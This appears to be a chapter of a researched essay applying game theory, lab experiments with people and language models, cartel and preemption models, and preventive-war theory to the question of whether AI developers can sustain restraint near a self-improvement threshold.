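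A larger gain from defecting alone gives A less reason to imitate tit-for-tat, and it may also reduce B's doubt about A's type. In the formula of Kreps and colleagues, at a doubt of 10%, each extra point for a lone defector adds ten rounds to the closing phase in which defection is possible. The formula assumes that taking turns at cheating earns fewer points than steady cooperation, which with these payoffs limits the lone defector to 6 points, so it does not cover very large gains. The incentive to imitate tit-for-tat can still be estimated beyond that limit. With 100 rounds to go, mutual cooperation is worth about 200 points more to A than mutual defection, so if A can gain 1,000 points from a single defection, A's reputation is not worth keeping. B's doubt may shrink because, in Rosenthal's 1981 calculation, a player becomes more likely to choose the better option as the difference between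 the options grows. B would therefore find it harder to believe that any rival would pass up 1,000 points to return a favor.

An uncertain end date also helps less when there is more to gain from cheating. Suppose that in Salmi's partnership, a partner who works loses 3.6 points instead of 2 and still brings the other 4. The chance of another period must then be at least 90% instead of 50%, and the simple arrangement fails if the chance that both partners leave on the same date is more than about 5%. Even an endless game can unravel when the gain from cheating is large enough. Benoît and Krishna describe an endless prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 2 points a round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. The discount factor starts close to 1 and gradually falls toward one half, where all future cooperation together is worth 2 points. If a lone defector gets 4 points, cheating gains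 2. The future is always worth slightly more than that, so the players can cooperate forever. If a lone defector gets 5 points, cheating gains 3. The future is eventually worth less than that, so cooperation stops at that point, and the players then defect in every earlier round too.

The effect of a large gain depends largely on whether it has a fixed date. Suppose a lone defector gets 100 points in the final round and only 5 in any earlier one, and B thinks there is a 10% chance that A plays tit-for-tat. B can get the 100 points only if A cooperates in the final round, so B must cooperate in the round before. The chance of getting them is worth about 10 points, while cheating one round early would gain B at most 2. The large final gain therefore gives B a reason to cooperate until the last round. But a permanent advantage in AI has no fixed date, so a developer that cheats early reaches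 it sooner and then no longer needs anyone's cooperation.

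## What people and language models do as the end nears, 1986 to 2025

Theories of cooperation in games with a known end predict different behavior. Players who reason backward from the last round will defect from the start. Players who hide their selfishness, as Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues supposed, will cooperate from their first game and stop shortly before the end. Players who cannot reason back through many rounds will cooperate more in long games than in short ones, but should stop as they gain experience. Since the 1980s, economists have had several hundred students and online volunteers play such games for small sums, and no single theory explains how they played.

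### Learning to defect first

In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames* (1986), Selten and Stoecker had 35 first-year economics and business students at the University of Bielefeld play a ten-round prisoner's dilemma 25 times, changing opponents after each game. The students sat in separate rooms and gave their decisions by intercom. In each round, mutual cooperation paid each player 60 pfennigs and mutual defection paid each 10. If only one player defected, the defector gained 145 and the other lost 50. The students also wrote down their reasons and what they expected of their opponent, so Selten and Stoecker could often tell when a player had meant to defect, even if the opponent defected first.

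The students first learned to cooperate, then began planning to defect earlier. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017), which reanalyzes earlier experiments and adds a new one, reports that steady cooperation followed by steady defection occurred in only 18% of the first five games but 96% of the last five. Nearly everyone had experienced such an ending by the 13th game. The average planned round of first defection then fell from 9.2 in that game to 7.4 in the 25th, counting a plan never to defect as round 11. Averages for the six groups of players ranged from 5.5 to 9.0 in the final game. Three students never planned to defect and wrote that this was a matter of principle.

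These results count against the reputation theory as an account of beginners, because the theory assumes players who understand the game too well to need ten games of practice. Backward induction fits the results better, except that the students worked it out from experience, one round at a time. A student whose opponent had defected in round 9 would plan to defect a little sooner in the next game.

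Selten and Stoecker turned this into a learning model with three probabilities. If a player's opponent defected first, the player moves his own planned defection one round earlier with probability $\alpha$. If both defected in the same round, he moves it one round earlier with probability $\beta$. If he defected first, he may have been too hasty, so he moves it one round later with probability $\gamma$. In a very large population where everyone has the same three probabilities, the planned defections end up bunched near either the last round or the first. With $\beta=0.1$ and $\gamma=0.4$, nearly everyone eventually defects in rounds 8 to 10 if $\alpha$ is 0.264, but in rounds 1 to 3 if it is 0.265.

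With only six players, the model always ends in defection from round 1, though this may take a very long time. The latest round in which anyone plans to defect can move earlier but never later. Selten and Stoecker cautioned that slight departures from the model's rules might preserve some cooperation, and they did not claim to know how their students would have played after many more games.

Companies and governments make decisions in groups, which may make cooperation unravel faster. In a 2016 experiment that Embrey and colleagues describe, Kagel and McGee had pairs of people discuss each move freely and choose it together. These teams defected earlier than individuals did, and their cooperation unraveled faster, though it never disappeared. In their discussions, the teams tried to defect one round before the opponent without considering that the opponent might be planning the same thing.

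### Reputation and ordinary goodwill

In *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1993), Andreoni and Miller tested the reputation theory by changing a player's chance of meeting a genuine tit-for-tat player. Every subject made 200 choices. One group played 20 ten-round games, each with a new partner. Two other groups did the same, but the chance that a partner was a computer playing tit-for-tat was 50% in one group and 0.1% in the other. A fourth group changed partners after every round, so nobody in it could build a reputation.

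According to Embrey and colleagues, cooperation was highest in the group with the 50% chance and lowest in the group that kept changing partners. By the end of the session, the three groups playing ten-round games cooperated in more than 60% of first rounds but fewer than 10% of last rounds. In the fourth group, cooperation fell below 30% in the last ten rounds.

Andreoni and Miller took this as strong support for the theory, and the groups fall in the order it predicts. But the experiment tests only the direction of the effect. With these payoffs, the bound Kreps and colleagues proved is 23 rounds even when the chance of meeting tit-for-tat is 50%, so it guarantees nothing in a ten-round game. The group with the 0.1% chance also cooperated about as much as the group with only human partners. Andreoni and Miller suggested that people bring some "homemade altruism" to the game. If players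 already expect this of each other, a very small chance of meeting a computer that plays tit-for-tat does little to increase cooperation.

Two later experiments that Embrey and colleagues review make the theory look incomplete. In 1996, Cooper and colleagues found that people cooperated less in single-round games than in ten-round games, but cooperation in the single-round games was still clearly above zero. Nobody can build a reputation in a single round with a stranger, so some of the cooperation must have had another source. In 2015, Cox and colleagues removed the doubt about the partner on which the theory depends. One player moved first, after seeing how the partner had behaved in an earlier game. If cooperation depended on selfish players hiding their selfishness, this should have reduced it, but cooperation increased. Cox and colleagues proposed that people decide in advance how long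 they will return favors and then don't think further about what the partner may be planning.

A government that publishes its record of restraint may therefore gain trust even if the record shows when it stopped cooperating. The experiment is only weak evidence for this, because the players could not falsify their histories.

### The value of cooperation and its risk

Dal Bó (2002), in *Cooperation under the shadow of the future*, separated the effect of a known last round from the effect of a game's length. In some sessions, chance decided after each round whether the game would continue. In others, players knew the game would last a fixed number of rounds, equal to the average length of the random games. For example, a game with a 75% chance of continuing lasts four rounds on average, so its players could expect to play for about as much money as players in a fixed four-round game.

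Embrey and colleagues report in their review that first-round cooperation was much higher with the random ending. Of the 192 people who played the fixed-length games, those in four-round games cooperated about a third of the time in their first game and about a fifth in their last. The theory of repeated games predicts the difference between random and fixed endings. With Dal Bó's two sets of payoffs, grim trigger can sustain cooperation at a discount factor of about 0.45 or 0.54, well below 0.75. Some people still try to guess when a game will stop. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment with computer opponents, some players defected after a period of cooperation, perhaps hoping to do so just before the end.

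People also cooperate more in longer games, which many researchers had attributed to the difficulty of reasoning backward through many rounds. Embrey and colleagues tested a simpler explanation with students at New York University, who played either four-round or eight-round games. In both the "easy" and "difficult" versions, players got 51 points each for mutual cooperation and 39 each for mutual defection. A lone defector got 63 points and the other player 22 in the easy version, while in the difficult version the defector got 87 and the other player 5.

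Suppose a player is choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection, and knows that the partner has chosen one of the two. In the easy four-round game, two grim-trigger players get 204 points each. A permanent defector who meets grim trigger gets 63 points once and 39 three times, or 180 in all. Grim trigger is therefore worth 24 points more against a partner who also plays it. Against a permanent defector it costs 17 points, the difference between 39 and 22 in the first round. The two choices are equally good when the probability that the partner plays grim trigger is

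$$p=\frac{17}{17+24}\approx 0.41.$$

A player should cooperate if they think the probability is higher and defect if they think it is lower. Players can gain more from cooperating in a longer game, but the possible loss stays the same because a grim-trigger player can be cheated only once. The table shows this calculation and the share of players who cooperated in the first round for all four games. Each student played 20 or 30 games with changing partners.

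| Game | Gain if the partner plays grim trigger | Loss if the partner always defects | Probability needed | First-round cooperation, games 1–15 | First-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 0 | 34 | 100% | 29% | 20% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 24 | 17 | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| Difficult, 8 rounds | 48 | 34 | 41% | 49% | 57% |
| Easy, 8 rounds | 72 | 17 | 19% | 80% | 88% |

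Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game required the same probability of a cooperative partner for cooperation to be worthwhile. If long games protect cooperation because people cannot reason through them, the students should have cooperated more in the eight-round game, but the difference was not statistically significant. They seem to have weighed what they could gain from cooperating against the risk that their partner would not. For AI developers, this means that a distant threshold helps mainly because there is still a lot to gain from restraint before it. That gain will shrink as the threshold approaches, whether or not anyone reasons backward from the end.

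The same experiment explains why earlier results seemed to conflict. Selten and Stoecker saw defection move earlier with experience, while in Andreoni and Miller's ordinary ten-round games the average round of first defection moved later, from 1.5 in the first game to 5.5 in the last. Beginners often switch back and forth between cooperating and defecting, and many defect early for no clear reason. With practice they settle on a plan to cooperate until a certain round and then defect for good. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fits such a plan rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. As early mistakes became rarer, the average first defection moved later, even though players who already had a plan were moving their planned defection earlier. Selten and Stoecker started their count at the 13th game, when most of the early confusion was over.

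Among pairs who both cooperated in the first round of the easy eight-round game, the most common round for the first defection came about one round earlier with every ten games played. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each student and simulated 1,000 games. Cooperation kept falling but did not disappear. By the thousandth game it was about 20% in round 4 and 1% in round 8, while first-round cooperation could stay above 80% for a very long time. When they gave the same simulated players the difficult payoffs, overall cooperation dropped below 10% in fewer than 50 games, so the payoffs mattered more than the kind of people playing.

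### A month of daily games

Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017), in *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, directly observed how people play over hundreds of games. They recruited 113 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 94 completed the experiment. Participants played up to 20 ten-round games a day, with changing, anonymous partners, for 20 weekdays in August 2015. In each round, both players got 5 points if they cooperated and 3 if they defected, while a lone defector got 7 and the other player 1.

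More than 80% of the players cooperated in the first round on the first day. During the first week they defected earlier from day to day, much as in the shorter experiments. After about the seventh day, the day-to-day changes were no longer statistically significant. By then, 58 players had gradually started to defect earlier. In at least 80% of their games, the other 36 players (almost 40%) kept cooperating until their partner defected. These 36 earned less than the others on every day after the first. In a survey at the end, 38 people said they had deliberately avoided defecting first throughout the experiment.

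These resilient cooperators could have stopped the unraveling. Suppose that 40% of partners never defect first and the other 60% are selfish and defect in every round. A selfish player who instead plans to cooperate through round 9 and defect in round 10 will earn 52 points against a resilient cooperator, compared with 34 for permanent defection, and will lose only 2 points against a permanent defector. The average gain is 0.4 × 18 − 0.6 × 2 = 6 points per game, so if cooperation unraveled completely, selfish players would do better by cooperating again. But if all the other selfish players wait until round 10 to defect, one who defects in round 9 gains 2 points against 60% of partners and loses 2 against 40%. Selfish players therefore have a reason to defect somewhat earlier than each other, but not to abandon cooperation entirely.

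Embrey and colleagues found otherwise in their simulations, where cooperation declined only slightly faster when they removed the most cooperative players. Mao and colleagues have better evidence about the long run, since they watched real people for hundreds of games instead of extrapolating from 30. But they chose conditions very favorable to cooperation. With their payoffs and ten rounds, a player needs to see at least an 11% chance that the partner plays grim trigger for cooperation to be worthwhile, compared with 19% in the easiest game at New York University.

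Refusing to cheat also cost players very little. The average player earned $4.47 a day, or about 22 cents per ten-round game, so the extra 2 points for cheating in the last round were worth roughly a cent. Nobody knows how many of the 36 would have refused to cheat for a thousand dollars. The people in a company who would refuse may also not be the ones who make the decision.

### Language models when a game may stop at any time

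Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran similar tests on AI models in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. Six of their seven tournaments began with two copies each of one Google model, one OpenAI model and ten standard strategies, including tit-for-tat and grim trigger. Every player met every other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each of five phases, the researchers added copies of the more successful strategies and removed some of the others. Before every move, they reminded the models of the rules, the history of the match and the chance that it would end after the current round. They asked each model to maximize its total score and to explain its choice.

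The first two tournaments used GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Later ones used GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which cooperated at these rates:

| Chance that the match ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

With these payoffs, grim trigger supports cooperation only if the match has at least a 50% chance of continuing. In line with theory, Gemini cooperated in the two tournaments above that level and almost never in the one below it. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the one below it. In that tournament, Gemini increased from 2 to 16 of the 24 copies, while GPT-4o mini had none left by the third phase. Gemini averaged 2.21 points per move and GPT-4o mini 2.17, so the selection rule turned a small difference in score into a large difference in the number of copies.

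The models' explanations suggest why they differed. Payne and Alloui-Cros had two other language models classify a tenth of the nearly 32,000 explanations. The Google models mentioned how long the match might last in about 95% of the sample, and the OpenAI models in about 76%. The paper's breakdown by tournament implies lower figures, about 70% and 58%, so the difference between the companies' models is more reliable than the percentages. In the tournament with the 75% chance of ending, Gemini mentioned it in 146 of 148 explanations and GPT-4o mini in three of only ten. In one explanation, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance but cooperated because this "could foster trust".

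Payne and Alloui-Cros conclude that such reasoning guided the models' choices, and some of their data fit that conclusion. When the game had a 25% chance of ending, the Google models cooperated in 63% of the sampled moves where they mentioned the horizon and in 82% of those where they did not. When the chance was 10%, the two rates were almost the same. But a model can produce an explanation that matches its move without having chosen the move for that reason.

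In the seventh tournament, Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model, joined GPT-4o mini and Gemini, and each match had a 10% chance of ending after every round. All three models cooperated in more than 90% of their moves. But in the round after a partner cheated them, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%.

Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The models were also small, and their makers have since released much more capable ones. Most importantly for the unraveling argument, the chance of ending stayed the same throughout each match. The tournaments therefore test how models respond to the likelihood of future rounds, but not whether they reason backward from a last round that both sides can foresee.

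### When there is more to gain by cheating

The last round of the prisoner's dilemma experiments above paid no more than any other, so the centipede game is a closer model of a growing prize. *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) used a version in which a pile of money grew as long as both players left it alone, and whoever ended the game took the larger share. According to Embrey and colleagues, fewer than 10% of players ended the game at the first move even after ten games, and fewer than 2% did in the longer version. Most people learned to take the money sooner, though some never took it. *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the study and found somewhat faster unraveling.

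McKelvey and Palfrey explained their results with a version of the reputation theory. If there is a small chance that the other player is an altruist, a selfish player may pass early on but becomes more likely to take the money as the pile grows. The experiment shows that a large prize at the end need not cause an early rush. But players in the centipede game reach the larger pile only by waiting, whereas a developer could reach a permanent advantage sooner by cheating.

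Friedman and Oprea varied the gain from cheating in a 2012 experiment that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed. Thirty people played eight-round games with four sets of payoffs. One unit here is the difference between a player's payoffs from mutual cooperation and mutual defection in one round. When a lone defector earned two thirds of a unit more than under mutual cooperation, the first defection came in round 6.1 on average by the players' last game with those payoffs. When the gain was twice as large and the loss from being cheated was the same, it came in round 4.4. In the other two games, where a cheated player lost far more, raising the gain from two units to four made little difference, and the first defection came in about round 3.6 in both.

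Friedman and Oprea also ran a version without rounds, in which players could change their moves at any moment. Cooperation rose sharply, because the victim could respond before the cheat had gained much. AI developers would be closer to this version if they could detect a rival's speed-up within days and still do something about it, but past the self-improvement threshold a quick response might no longer help.

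The players in these experiments learned about the ending by playing repeatedly with new partners, whereas AI developers would approach the threshold only once. The first game of each experiment may therefore be a better guide than the last. In the three ten-round experiments that Embrey and colleagues reanalyzed, between 36% and 61% of players cooperated in the first round of their first game, and between 14% and 22% cooperated in that game's tenth round. Beginners were less cooperative at the start than experienced players, and mostly more cooperative at the end. Developers have more time to think than these beginners did, and far more reason to, so they may not need practice to learn about the ending.

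None of these prisoner's dilemmas offered anything like a permanent advantage. In the games that Embrey and colleagues ran or reanalyzed, the gain from a single defection never exceeded the value of four rounds of mutual cooperation. A prize much smaller than permanent victory would be enough to remove the case for cooperating. In the easy eight-round game, where 88% of players cooperated at the start, a lone defector got 63 points for the round. If that payoff had been 135 points, permanent defection would have earned as much as cooperation against a grim-trigger partner. The two did earn the same in the difficult four-round game, where first-round cooperation fell to 20%.

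## Growing temptations and permanent shifts of power, 1985 to 2014

When two firms collude to keep prices high, either can gain more by cheating in a good year than in a bad one, because it captures a larger market. A developer near the self-improvement threshold may also have more to gain by abandoning restraint, but its advantage might be permanent. From the mid-1980s, economists studied how cartels and firms with new technologies cope when the gains from cheating change over time, and political scientists later studied the same problem for states whose relative power is changing.

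### Cartels in good years

*A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms* (Rotemberg and Saloner, 1986) examines firms that collude without a contract and go back to competing if one of them cheats. The firms learn how strong demand is before they set each year's price. Strong demand raises what a firm can gain that year by undercutting the others, but not what it would lose afterwards, which depends on average demand in future years. Collusion is therefore hardest to sustain when demand is strong.

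In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a good year amounts to a larger payoff for a lone defector. If that payoff is $T$ instead of 5, grim trigger supports cooperation only when

$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{T-3}{T-1}.$$

| Lone defector's payoff | Gain from cheating once | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 9 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 21 | 18 | 0.90 |
| 41 | 38 | 0.95 |
| 201 | 198 | 0.99 |

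A player with a discount factor of 0.9 will resist any prize up to 21 points. When the prize is 201 points, a 2% chance that the game will end after this round makes cheating worthwhile, even for a perfectly patient player. The result is the same whether the large prize is available once or in every round, because a player who takes it will never again meet a cooperating rival.

A cartel can survive a boom by lowering its price, which reduces what a member gains by undercutting the others. In a simple example, two firms each earn 10 at the best cartel price in a slow year and 50 in a boom, and the two kinds of year are equally likely. The discount factor is 0.6, so a profit of 1 in every future year is worth 1.5 today. A firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole market and doubles its profit that year, so in a boom it gains 50. The future profits it would lose average 30 a year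 and are worth 45, which is too little to deter it. If the firms instead lower their boom price until each earns 30, undercutting gains 30. Future profits then average 20 a year and are worth 30, which is just enough to deter it.

The working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the full cartel price and open competition. In the example, such firms would earn nothing in a boom. Their future profits would average 5 a year and be worth 7.5, less than the 10 a firm can gain by cheating in a slow year. The cartel would therefore fail in slow years as well, even though nobody knows when the next boom will come.

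This suggests that AI developers should prefer restraint that they can loosen gradually, rather than a pause that either holds or collapses, because a developer that is already working fairly fast has less to gain by speeding up. But loosening restraint also brings the threshold closer, whereas a cartel's price cut does not bring on the next boom.

Evidence for the cartel theory is mixed. Rotemberg and Saloner pointed to price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s, both in periods of high demand. They also found, to their surprise, that cement prices tended to fall when the economy grew, although economists had often cited cement as an industry whose cartels broke up in recessions. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, a study of manufacturing, found little sign of price wars in industries dominated by a few firms, whether in booms or recessions. It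 did find that prices moved against the business cycle more strongly in industries with high profit margins, as the theory predicts.

Booms pass, however, and the firms then face the same future as before. A permanent advantage would change the future itself. Say that cheating earns A 5 points now and gives it a probability $w$ of winning for good, after which it gets 5 points in every later round. If it fails to win, both players defect from then on and A gets 1. Cooperation is then the better choice only if

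$$\delta\;\ge\;\frac{0.5}{1-w}.$$

With no chance of winning, A needs a discount factor of at least the familiar 0.5. With a 40% chance, it needs at least 0.83, and with a 45% chance, 0.91. Once the chance reaches 50%, no discount factor below 1 is high enough. Patience helps much less here than in an ordinary repeated game because most of the prize, like the punishment, lies in the future.

### Moving just before the rival

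Unlike a cartel, which has to wait for a boom, an AI developer can choose when to bid for the lead. Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, studied firms that can likewise choose when to adopt a new technology. Adoption gets cheaper with time, so a firm without rivals would wait, but the first of two rivals to adopt gains an advantage over the other.

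Suppose that whichever of two firms, A and B, adopts first earns 40 if it does so in year 8, the best date, and 6 less for each year earlier. The second firm earns 10 in any case. If B plans to adopt in year 8, A can adopt in year 7 and earn 34 instead of 10. B would then rather adopt in year 6 and earn 28. This continues back to year 3, when the first firm also earns 10 and neither has a reason to move earlier. One firm therefore adopts five years too soon and earns no more than the second.

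The firms choose the date themselves, and each only has to see what the other could gain by moving first. Neither needs to know in advance when the last round will come, as the players must for a ten-round game to unravel. An uncertain threshold therefore protects AI developers less than an uncertain last round protects the players of a repeated game. In earlier models by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, firms committed to adoption dates in advance, so no firm could move its date up to get ahead of a rival. AI developers could do the same only if they had a way to make their schedules binding.

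Fudenberg and Tirole also proved that both firms waiting can be an equilibrium if the gain from preemption is small enough. If each could earn 45 by waiting until year 10 and adopting together, neither would want to jump ahead for 40. The early rush is still an equilibrium too, so each firm must expect the other to be patient. Developers might meet this condition if extra years of safety research made the technology much more valuable to all of them, but a permanent advantage for the first developer would make the gain from preemption very large.

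With more than two firms, the first mover does not generally lose all of its advantage. Secrecy can also slow the rush to move first. In *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010) model players who each become active at a random, secret time and cannot tell whether they have a rival until the rival moves. They find that this uncertainty tends to preserve some of the gains from waiting. The leading AI developers know who their main rivals are, so the result applies to them only to the extent that they are unsure how far those rivals have progressed.

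Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues showed in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that under some conditions an arbitrarily small lead is enough to make rivals give up. The outcome depends on whether a firm that is behind can jump into the lead without first drawing level. If it cannot, it expects to lose any contest and stops spending, which lets the leader slow down. Both firms keep racing if the one behind can jump ahead. A small lead is therefore unlikely to discourage AI laggards before the threshold, when they can still catch up, but it might do so afterwards.

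### Promises from a rising power

A leader that expects to become much stronger might offer its rivals a share of its future gains if they let it proceed in peace. The rivals may find this offer hard to believe, as states long have with similar offers. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that because war is destructive, two states should nearly always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. He found two main reasons why rational states might still fight. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and an incentive to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain.

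The second problem is most severe when power is shifting. A rising state would like to promise not to exploit its future strength, and a declining state would like to accept. But as Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, both know the promise will be worthless once the rising state is dominant. The declining state may therefore fight while it still can.

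Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a pie of size 1 in every period, and state 1 is rising while state 2 declines. They cannot avoid war if

$$\delta M_1(t+1)-M_1(t)\;>\;B-\left[M_1(t)+M_2(t)\right].$$

Here $B$ is the present value of all the pies, which is $1/(1-\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the discount factor. $M_1(t)$ and $M_2(t)$ are what states 1 and 2 can each secure by fighting in period $t$, and $M_1(t+1)$ is what state 1 can secure by fighting one period later. The left side measures how far power shifts in one period. The right side is what the two states would save by not fighting.

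Powell derived the inequality from the best offer that state 1 can make. State 1 can give up the whole pie today and promise part of the later pies, but state 2 would not believe a promise that left state 1 with less than $M_1(t+1)$, because state 1 could get that much by fighting next period. If the best believable offer is worth less to state 2 than war, state 2 attacks.

For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, all the pies together are worth 10, and a war that destroys 20% of their value leaves 8. State 1 would have a 30% chance of winning the war today and a 70% chance from next year on. Fighting now is worth 0.3 × 8 = 2.4 to state 1 and 5.6 to state 2. Next year it will be worth 5.6 to state 1. The left side of the inequality is 0.9 × 5.6 − 2.4 = 2.64 and the right side is 10 − 8 = 2, so the states fight. Both would have preferred a peaceful division that gave state 1 a total of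 4 and state 2 a total of 6. But without war, state 2 can count on at most 1 today and 0.9 × 4.4 later, or 4.96 in total, which is less than the 5.6 it expects from fighting now.

The speed of a shift in power matters as much as its size. If state 1's chance of winning rose from 30% to 70% in four yearly steps of ten points, the left side would never exceed 0.48, and the states could stay at peace throughout. By this reasoning, slow progress toward the self-improvement threshold would be safer than a sudden jump, even if the same developer ended up ahead.

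For very patient states, the condition for war reduces to $\Delta(1-d)>d$, where $\Delta$ is the rise in state 1's chance of winning and $d$ is the share of value that war destroys. If war destroys 20% of the value, a rise of more than 25 percentage points leads to war. If it destroys half or more, no rise is large enough, because a chance of winning cannot rise by more than 100 percentage points.

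Powell found the same mechanism in two other situations. In the first, a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival a chance to strike first, which amounts to a shift of power if striking first is a large advantage. In the second, states bargain over something that is itself a source of strength, such as high ground on a border. Fearon had shown that the stronger side may then take one small piece after another without provoking a war, provided that each piece adds only slightly to its strength. But if the next piece includes a mountain pass that makes an attack much easier, the other side may fight rather than give it up. Powell calculated that a patient state will fight if the jump in its rival's strength is large enough. If war destroys 20%, the jump again has to be at least 25 points. A developer faces a similar choice if it believes that conceding a few months to its rivals could let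 one of them cross the threshold.

This theory does not explain every war in which power was shifting. It implies that a rising state should avoid war, because it will grow stronger by waiting, yet Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count Germany and Japan in the Second World War among the weak and rising states that fought anyway. For companies, the equivalent of war may be an all-out race, which wastes money and reduces safety but gives each a chance to secure its position before a rival becomes too strong. Governments could both race and go to war. The LessWrong essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to governments and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

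### Power shifts that rivals cannot see

Fearon and Powell's example of preventive war treats the shift in power as something neither state chooses, as when one economy grows faster than the other. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, pointed out that most large and rapid shifts come from a decision to invest in weapons. If a stronger rival can see the investment, the state making it can expect an attack before the weapons are ready, so it decides not to invest. With perfect transparency, the threat of preventive war keeps the peace without being carried out.

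Secrecy removes this protection. A state that can arm in secret may hope to reveal its new strength only when it is too late for anyone to respond. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, so even a state that has not armed can suffer a preventive war. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over suspected weapons programs, and inspectors later found no active ones.

A variation on the numbers above illustrates how much suspicion this takes. State 2 cannot see whether state 1 is building a weapon that will raise state 1's chance of winning from 30% to 70% next year. If state 1 is not building it, peace is worth up to 7.6 to state 2, because state 2 has to leave state 1 only the 2.4 that state 1 would get from war. If state 1 is building it, peace is worth about 4.7 to state 2. An immediate attack is worth 5.6 either way, so state 2 should attack if it is more than about 69%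 sure that the weapon exists. If the weapon would make state 1's victory certain, that threshold falls to about 40%.

Developers who want to restrain each other therefore need to see what their rivals are doing, especially when they think the threshold is close, because smaller suspicions are then enough to end restraint. Some writers on AI have proposed a threat of sabotage that would serve the same purpose as a threat of preventive war. By Debs and Monteiro's reasoning, it would deter a secret project only if rivals could detect the project in time, and it would endanger honest developers who could not prove their honesty.

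### The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For four years after the Second World War, only the United States had the atomic bomb, which many people expected to be decisive, and the Soviet Union was secretly trying to build its own. Some prominent people wanted to exploit this advantage before it disappeared. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic weapons. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, said publicly in 1948 that the Western powers should press their demands on Moscow while they alone had the bomb.

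The American government first tried to negotiate. In 1946 it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy and offered to give up its own bombs once the controls were in place. Soviet diplomats wanted the bombs destroyed before that. Each side asked the other to give up its protection in return for a promise about the future, and they never agreed.

Historians have proposed many reasons why the United States did not issue an ultimatum or start a war. According to Blackwell's *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, the political scientist George Quester examined all of them in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000). Moral reluctance surely played a part, but military weakness may have been reason enough. The American arsenal was modest, and the Soviet army could have overrun much of Western Europe. In May 1949 a committee reporting to the American military chiefs concluded that atomic attacks on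 seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. In Powell's terms, the war would have destroyed a great deal, and the United States could not be sure of winning it.

American leaders also thought they had more time. In July 1949 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, with roughly the power of the one dropped on Nagasaki (Carnegie Council, 2010). The first American test had been on July 16, 1945, so the monopoly lasted four years and six weeks. Much as Debs and Monteiro's theory would suggest, the stronger side discovered the power shift only after it had happened.

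Preventive war came up again after the United States lost its nuclear monopoly. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the country to war or dictatorship. In that case, he added, the government would have to consider whether its duty to future generations required it to start a war at the best available moment. Powell treats the cost of deterrence as a separate cause of war, since Eisenhower believed that deterrence would work but doubted that the country could afford it forever. A developer that has to match its rivals' spending year after year could have the same worry.

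The monopoly shows that a lead can look decisive without being usable, and that the leader can badly misjudge how long it will last. Both points count against assuming that the first developer to cross the threshold will automatically win for good. But this is a single case, and it shows only what a strong state does when its advantage is about to shrink. A developer about to cross the self-improvement threshold would expect its advantage to grow, so the developers behind it would have the reason to act first.

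Atomic bombs also did not help their owner design better bombs, so the American lead could not grow by itself while Soviet scientists worked to close it. And the United States could have used its lead only by fighting a terrible war. An AI developer might be able to overtake or disable its rivals with far less destruction. If a conflict destroyed only 5% of what was at stake instead of half, a shift of little more than five percentage points would meet Powell's condition for patient states.

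## Self-improvement described as the last round, 2009 to early 2026

From 2009 on, a small group of writers argued that a lead in AI, unlike the American lead in atomic bombs, could grow by itself. They had in mind an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI systems designs a better one until progress far outpaces human research. At first they worried mainly that countries could not enforce treaties on such a technology. By early 2026 the argument had become the stronger claim that no rational country or company could hold back at all, because whoever won the race would end it permanently.

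### A violation that nobody could punish

Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) took up a dispute over regulation. Some authors wanted governments to slow AI research to allow time to make it safe. Others replied that countries would compete and the rules would fail, some citing failed efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Shulman examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons, and Shulman and Armstrong (2011) extended the comparison.

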